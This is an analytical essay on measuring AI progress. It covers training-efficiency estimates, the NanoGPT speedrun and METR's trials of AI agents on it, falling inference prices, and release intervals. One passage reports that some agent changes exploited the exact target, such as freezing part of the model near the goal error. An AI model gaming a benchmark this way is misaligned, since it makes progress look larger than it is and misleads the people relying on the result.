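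Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The conference version of their paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. That interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the pace of research, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. They also tested whether progress had sped up after various dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic change, but they did not have enough data to detect a modest one.

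The fit does not easily separate the effects of methods and compute, because developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any date. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, cites Parker Whitfill's argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption could bias the result either way, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

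A simpler method is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. A line through only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

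MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. These figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from someone else's training compute.

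In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used their merged capability scale in place of a single score. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since each generation shared one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With k from LLaMA 2 alone the factor is 4, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20. When extra compute seems to buy little, the formula has to credit methods with more of the improvement.

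### Old inventions and better data

Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this odd because the two models do not look very different as algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing factor by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Then they varied the amount of compute. The Transformer, the architecture that almost all language models have used since its invention in 2017, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at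 a higher one. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a much larger gain:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

By this estimate, measured efficiency rose 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and two innovations account for 88% of the gain. Both become more valuable as compute grows. If researchers had made no further discoveries after inventing the Transformer, larger compute budgets alone would have kept measured efficiency rising for years. The apparent rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger modern models whose efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with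 LSTMs and 0% when compared with an ordinary Transformer. So a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score may reflect an old discovery and a bigger budget, and it could slow if compute growth slowed, even if researchers remained just as productive.

The evidence for this comes from very small models. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 compute budgets are about 10^22, so Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves across five orders of magnitude. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the gap between the curves' slopes by 25% in either direction, but nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP to check.

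Data is the other large part of what people call algorithmic progress. The fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cannot distinguish a better algorithm from cleaner text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by training small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the two gains overlap, together they made training 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying them would give.

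Some of this is research, such as learning which web pages to discard, and some is closer to buying data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI companies. He also points out that modern data concentrates on skills people care about and measure. An older model such as Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, but no benchmark tests for that. A model can therefore reach a fixed score more cheaply because its training data resembles the test more closely.

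The estimates differ partly because they count different things:

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
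| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Merged capability scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025, forecast for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects random variation between their runs and leaves out the larger uncertainty about whether their recipes and datasets represent the best of each year. The estimates at the bottom of the table include some of the gains from training after the first phase, such as teaching models to reason, which the small experiments omit. We can be fairly confident that the compute needed for a fixed score falls at least 1.5-fold a year, and it probably falls several-fold. None of these studies is precise enough to show whether the rate changed in 2026.

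### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest with fixed rules, avoids many of these problems. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, and everyone uses the same training text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

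Gundlach puts this progress at only about 1.6-fold a year, because he treats the starting point as the 2019 standard and spreads the gain over seven years. Over the contest itself, the rate is more than sixfold a year. Much of the early progress came from catching up with existing techniques. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold. Techniques they adapted gave a further 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas they invented gave a further 1.6-fold.

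In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work this progress had taken. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for those six records, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

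This figure is the price of one unit of research progress, a 1% cut in training time. Halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, since 0.99^69 is about one half, and so costs about $170,000, or 1,100 hours. METR's totals are consistent with this. METR values all the work since 2024 at $250,000, including $50,000 for work before record 19. The remaining $200,000 paid for a 57% reduction in training time, equivalent to 84 cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each.

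The price is an average over very uneven work. Among the six records, a 1% gain took between 4 and 53 hours. The early records cost only about $200 for each 1%, because most of the work had already been done for earlier papers. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews.

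A price like this separates two reasons for faster progress. If a laboratory doubles its research budget and the price stays the same, it gets twice as many improvements without becoming more productive. If AI makes researchers more productive, the price should fall. Economists would normally expect it to rise over time as ideas get harder to find. They often write this as

growth rate of efficiency = research effort × A^(−β)

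where A is the efficiency already achieved and β is how quickly further gains get harder. METR found that the price barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β of about zero. It doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find, so the steady price may conceal two large changes that happened to cancel.

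### What AI models achieved on the same task

METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had a budget of about $10,000 over five days, which covered running the model itself and using 32 H100 chips for experiments. METR reran the proposed solutions many times, because chance differences in timing can look like progress.

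For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains were entirely noise. Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Based on their whole budgets, each 1% cost roughly $7,000 with Opus 4.8 and $10,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people.

The models did better at the start of their runs. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used chips wastefully. But even free chips would not have raised the horizons much. A person can match a 1.5% gain for about $3,750, so an agent that stops improving at 1.5% cannot have a horizon above that amount.

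The horizons depend heavily on the estimated price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and GPT-5.5 is ahead at the lowest price. The measured gains of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable than the dollar figures.

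Some of the gains were also poor quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected changes that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once its error came within 0.001 of the goal.

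This is evidence against a large effect from agents working alone in mid-2026, at least on this task. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also did not measure people working with agents, which is how laboratories mostly use them. Four of the contest's records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

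### Small models, old standards and secret methods

A gain on a 124-million-parameter model may not carry over to a frontier model. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, did carry over to the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both from Chinese developers. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work at larger scale. The contest can also miss the biggest gains if they come from changes that help more as compute grows, as the Transformer did, since such changes may look unimpressive in a two-minute run. The better data in Patel and Han's experiments could instead overstate the gain for large models, since they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

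The cost of progress will probably differ at the frontier too. The two NanoGPT contributors each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records, and one told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. Researchers at large AI companies describe backlogs of experiments waiting for chips, so compute may account for most of the cost of a 1% gain there.

A standard also becomes less useful as it ages. AI companies no longer care how cheaply they can match GPT-2, and a text-prediction target doesn't measure how well a model reasons through a problem. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would. Public standards also leak into training data. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, the agents reproduced later improvements, sometimes openly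 from memory, so METR discarded those runs as evidence. A newer standard avoids the problem for a while, but it starts a new series that can't be compared directly with the old one.

Outsiders also have to work mostly with published methods. Patel and Han could test only public recipes, and Gundlach and colleagues stopped at innovations from 2023. If companies have found better techniques and kept them secret, both studies underestimate progress at the frontier. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods brought about a fourfold gain a year, but he published no calculation. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Someone could count the recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, although the company is only using its chips as well as before.

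A company could answer much of this question privately by training a model of the same size with each year's methods and recording the compute needed to reach the same score on an internal test. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show how much of the gain depends on scale. The company could then publish the year-to-year ratio of compute without revealing its methods.

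## What it costs to use a model of given ability

Anyone can look up what it costs to use a model, though few people train one to a fixed standard. Developers publish prices per million tokens and testers publish scores, so outsiders can track how quickly a given ability gets cheaper without knowing how developers cut the cost.

### Building a price series

The indicator is the lowest price, at a given date, among models that reach a given score on a benchmark:

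P(s, t) = lowest price among models released by date t that score at least s

Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so analysts need a way to combine the two prices. Epoch AI assumes three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at launch, which gives a blended price of

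(3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. To build a price series for that score, Epoch AI goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that scores at least 33% and costs less than every model before it.

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
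| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Claude 3 Opus came out on the same day as Claude 3 Haiku and also qualified, but its $30 price keeps it out of the series.

The price fell by a factor of 312 in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices, which gives 40-fold a year. But most of the fall came in less than eleven weeks in early 2024, when the lowest price dropped from $15 to $0.13. Ending the series in May 2024 would give about 130-fold a year, yet the price fell by only 8% over the following seven months.

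Small errors in the scores can also change which models qualify. Claude 3 Haiku qualifies with exactly 33%, and Epoch AI's scores on this test have a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI repeated this in 2025 for many different scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure comes from just four prices over seven months, for models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure assumes that pace lasted a full year.

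The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, halves every two months, or falls 64-fold a year. Other ways of fitting the same data give 33-fold to 146-fold a year. The cost per task of matching the original GPT-4 fell more slowly, from about $0.60 to $0.0014 over roughly two years. This is a 430-fold fall, compared with about 4,000-fold if the cost had halved every two months. Scores that models reached more recently, which have shorter price histories, presumably raise the average rate of decline.

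Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found much slower declines of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and then fitted

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

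where t is time and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval includes no fall at all.

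| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A million tokens, without reasoning models | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | A WeirdML task | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 33-fold to 146-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |

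Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, cover a later period, and include many more models. The token count probably matters most for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI left these models out because price per token would understate their cost. Among the models it included, the cost of running a benchmark fell almost as fast as the price per token. Where the gap was largest, the benchmark cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

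The difference in period is harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the market's earliest days, before their data begin. But when Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Prices may instead have levelled off during 2025, which only Gundlach and colleagues' data cover.

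Another likely reason is that Epoch AI starts each series with the first model to reach a score, when the ability is new and expensive. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost fell fastest for the highest GPQA scores, 31-fold a year in the top band compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single rate for "the price of AI" therefore doesn't show how much faster prices fall for new abilities than for old ones.

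Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower estimates. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year and calls the 2025 analysis less than ideal evidence, partly because that analysis leaves out reasoning models.

### Separating competition, hardware and algorithms

Prices can fall without any research if companies accept smaller profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Several companies usually sell access to the same open-weight model, and this competition should keep its price fairly close to the cost of running it.

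They then removed the effect of cheaper chips. They assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so they divided the yearly fall in open-weight prices by 1/0.7, or 1.43. For GPQA Diamond this gives

4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2

They attribute the remaining 3.2-fold fall to better algorithms. Dividing the trend for all models by the open-weight trend gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition:

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
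|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms' share, in logarithms | 70% | 48% |

A threefold yearly gain from algorithms is close to the 2.8-fold estimate for training efficiency from 231 past models. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the uncertainty is large. The intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost entirely on GPQA Diamond, so these data can't show that competition had any effect there. The result also depends on using only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers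 were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the test does not cover.

"Algorithms" is also a broad label here. It includes better training data, distillation from larger models, more efficient ways of running the same model, and designs such as mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, explains why it matters to separate out competition, which can't lower prices much below cost, whereas technical progress can continue. A commenter objected that even open-weight prices may not match the lowest possible cost, because companies charge for quick responses and could run the same model more cheaply if customers were willing to wait. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output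 prices. The usual three-to-one blend of input and output prices is therefore too optimistic for reasoning models, because much of their budget goes to output.

### Price per token and cost per task

Customers ultimately pay for finished work, and the cost of a task is

cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

with each quantity in tokens. Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and can reread at a discount, such as the earlier part of a long job.

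The cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the GPT-5.2 run cost about a third as much, which implies that each token cost around three times as much. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

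The cost of a task can rise even when token prices don't. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept Fable 5's main prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that the average task in its Intelligence Index cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1, compared with $3.14 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Without the cheaper cached input, the average task would have cost $5.16.

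A standard price series would have shown no difference between the two models, because the three-to-one blended price, $20 for both, leaves out cached input and the length of the answers. The $1.40 saving implies that the model rereads nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task, so for agents the discount on cached input can matter more than the advertised input price.

Two models with the same list prices can also cost very different amounts to use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the same $10 and $50 list prices as Claude Fable 5.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra matched Fable 5.1's score with about a third of the output tokens, at $3.26 a task instead of $7.63. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cost per task was only about 60% higher.

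Cost per task is the better measure of progress, but only if the test stays the same. Artificial Analysis estimated that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 a task on September 1 and, after introducing a new version of its index, $7.63 on September 9. The summary page *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives $10.85. The main list prices were the same each time, so a series that switched versions would show the cost nearly tripling because the test had changed.

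The measured fall in cost also depends on the score chosen as the threshold. On the scale in use on September 1, Fable 5 scored 62, and Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 63 at $2.34 a task. The cost of scoring at least 62 therefore fell by 25% in under two months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at about one third of Fable 5's cost, so a threshold one point lower gives a fall of about two-thirds. A single model can also have several costs, because users can choose its effort setting. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at $2.72 a task on its second-highest setting and 66 at $3.76 on its highest.

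### Flagship prices

The price of a company's best model changes differently from the price of a model of fixed ability. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 into three tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Number of prices | Time for price to halve | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
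| Economy | Below $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Above $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The fit for flagship models explains so little of the variation that Du concludes there is no clear exponential decline. In the economy tier, the fitted price falls 1.9-fold each year, far less than the 5-fold to 10-fold estimates, because Du does not hold ability fixed. The cheap models of 2026 are much better than those of 2023, and list prices do not reflect that improvement.

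Even so, Du's tiers make a price decline hard to detect. Du defines them by price, so a flagship model that drops below $5 leaves its tier. The sorting also seems inconsistent. Du gives GPT-4 as an example of a flagship model, but also starts the mid tier's price trajectory at GPT-4's $30 price.

Anthropic's prices are a simpler test of the conclusion, and they support it. In late 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at one-third of its predecessor's price. In June 2026 it launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, which had cost $5 for input and $25 for output. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running the full Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. In November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1. The price of its best model fell,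 rose and fell again in about a year. Anthropic still sold cheaper Opus models, so the trend also depends on whether "flagship" means the top of the range or a product name.

Du attributes the high flagship prices to a premium for reasoning, with reasoning models priced at an average of 31.5 times other models. That figure is the mean of four quarterly ratios ranging from 83 to 0.5. The lowest is from the quarter when DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du argues that the premium must reflect market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But Du has no evidence that DeepSeek made a profit at that price, or that the two models cost similar amounts to run.

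### Prices that do not follow costs

If zero prices count, the indicator stops working as soon as someone gives away a good enough model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists K2 Horizon and Command A+ at $0.00. Gundlach and colleagues exclude zero prices because they are probably promotions. Partial subsidies are much harder to find, since a company that sells at a loss to win customers doesn't have to disclose it.

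Competition from open-weight models limits what companies can charge for abilities that many models have. On one set of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost $3.48 a task, compared with $0.03, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Customers who need the higher score may pay a hundred times as much, but a company whose closed model lacked that advantage would struggle to charge a similar price.

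Du dates a break in token prices to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek was starting a price war with its V2 model at $0.14. Du interprets this as the point when competition became the main cause of falling prices. The timing fits the GPQA series, in which most of the fall came that spring. But better small models also arrived then, and timing alone can't separate their effect from that of competition. Du also chose the date by searching for the strongest break, which makes the result look more statistically significant than it is.

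Discounts create further gaps between price and cost. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a 50% discount on Opus 5 for customers who submit work in batches and can wait for the results. Anthropic normally charges 10% of the input price for cached text, but 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1. These discounts may partly reflect better engineering and are probably partly a commercial decision to attract people who run agents, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

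Chip shortages can keep prices up even when research is making models more efficient. A company that is short of capacity, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, has little reason to pass on efficiency gains, because it can already sell everything it produces. Prices could fall sharply when new data centres open, so a price series would show the improvement long after researchers made it.

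### Contamination and small models tuned to the test

One high score from a cheap model is enough to lower the measured price of an ability, so developers can lower it by tuning small models to well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident or use their knowledge of a benchmark to choose training data, and it thinks the second practice has become more common since 2024. Its 2026 article adds that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general use.

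Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, is one test of how much this matters. It is the last and cheapest model in 9 of the 21 series in Epoch AI's data, all of them on science, mathematics or coding tests. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 53% to 50% on GPQA Diamond and by 65% to 36% on a set of hard mathematics problems. But it ranked below GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

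Replacing the science test with the human votes gives these prices for December 2024:

| Ability level | Cheapest model by GPQA Diamond | Cheapest model by human votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $0.12 (Phi 4) | $0.13 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| GPT-4o | $0.12 (Phi 4) | $0.48 (DeepSeek-V3) |

At the level of GPT-4 Turbo, Phi 4 makes almost no difference to the result, because another cheap model had already reached that level on human votes, and the price had still fallen more than a hundredfold from $15. At the level of GPT-4o, the price is about a quarter as high when ability is measured by the science test as when it is measured by human votes. Epoch AI's fitted lines for that level imply that the price fell about 900-fold a year on the science test and about 180-fold a year on human votes. Tuning models to the test therefore seems to exaggerate the fastest trends, though most of the long-run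 decline also appears in human votes. Human votes are biased too, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

Costs also fell quickly on WeirdML, which gives some further support because its tasks are unusual and developers have less reason to prepare for them. The safest approach is to recompute each price series on a new test that the cheap models could not have seen. Researchers would have to do this soon after the models are released, because old models often become unavailable.

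### Old abilities and new ones

A score has no price until a model reaches it. When Fable 5 took first place in the Intelligence Index in June 2026, it was also the most expensive model on the list, at $3.25 a task. Its release therefore did not lower the price of any score that other models had already reached. A breakthrough in capability can leave every existing price series unchanged, and prices can keep falling for years after the best models stop improving.

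Falling prices show how fast existing abilities spread. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most capable models. Cheaper use can also speed up later research, since a laboratory can run more agents on the same budget. OpenAI's researchers have steeply increased their inference spending. If prices for a given ability are also falling, the amount of useful work they buy may be growing even faster.

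The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that progress at the frontier increasingly depends on longer and more expensive answers. He says reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of more output, which, unlike a training run, has to be paid for with every use. Epoch AI agrees with much of this but doubts that the cost will stay high. If the first AI able to do a certain job costs $50,000 to run, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Both can be right, because Ord is describing the newest abilities and Epoch AI is describing what those abilities cost later. Epoch AI also accepts that the fall might slow, since a model probably has to be a certain minimum size to be a capable general agent.

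Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved by 1.30 logits a year overall but by 0.68 at constant benchmark cost, so about half of their apparent progress accompanied higher spending. The difference was smaller on AIME (2.6 overall and 2.2 at constant cost) and SWE-bench Verified (1.10 and 0.89). Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, however, adjusting for cost did not change the rate of improvement. With so few models, it is unclear how much of the progress at the frontier came from longer and more expensive answers.

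## How often new models are released

People use release dates to check whether research is speeding up because the dates are public and usually exact. They quote three different numbers: the time between one company's releases, the time between releases across a group of companies, and the time a model stays the best available. One of these can rise while another falls, and none of them measures how much better each new model is.

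### Intervals within one company

The table lists each new name or version number that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered as their leading general-purpose model. It leaves out cheaper, "Pro" and coding-only versions. The number in brackets is how many days passed since the same company's previous entry. Most dates since 2025 come from Epoch AI's model list.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
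|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, Mar 14; GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 6 (237) | Claude, Mar 14; Claude 2, Jul 11 (119); Claude 2.1, Nov 21 (133) | Gemini 1.0, Dec 6 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, May 13 (189); o1-preview, Sep 12 (122); o1, Dec 17 (96) | Claude 3 Opus, Mar 4 (104); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 20 (108) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 15 (71) |
| 2025 | o3, Apr 16 (120); GPT-5, Aug 7 (113); GPT-5.1, Nov 13 (98); GPT-5.2, Dec 11 (28) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 24 (249); Opus 4, May 22 (87); Opus 4.1, Aug 5 (75); Sonnet 4.5, Sep 29 (55); Opus 4.5, Nov 24 (56) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Feb 5 (356); Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 25 (48); Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 18 (238) |
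| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4, Mar 5 (84); GPT-5.5, Apr 23 (49) | Opus 4.6, Feb 5 (73); Opus 4.7, Apr 16 (70); Opus 4.8, May 28 (42); Fable 5, Jun 9 (12) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 19 (93) |
| Since mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra, September | Opus 5, July; Fable 5.1, September; Fable 5.2, November | Gemini 4, autumn |

OpenAI's average interval between model releases fell from 136 days in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 67 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's was about 105 days in both 2024 and 2025, then fell to 49. Google's intervals range from 48 to 356 days with no clear trend.

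Anthropic's release intervals appear to shorten suddenly in 2026, partly because the count leaves out the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released in October 2024 under the old version number. Counting the upgrade splits the 249-day gap in half and lowers the 2025 average to 80 days, so the speed-up looks gradual and begins a year earlier.

The 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are misleading too, because Anthropic must have taken longer than that to develop Fable 5. Since June it has sold two lines of large models, Opus and the more expensive Fable, with overlapping release schedules. In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of a Fast Company article, Sullivan (2026) calculates that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September. Within the Fable line, however, Fable 5.1 came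 12 weeks after Fable 5.

By the same count, OpenAI slowed slightly, from one flagship every 46 days to one every 51. At both companies, the time between wholly new flagships barely changed during 2026. Sullivan says many releases repackage an existing flagship, often at a new price. On September 22, for example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models that use the advances in GPT-6 Astra.

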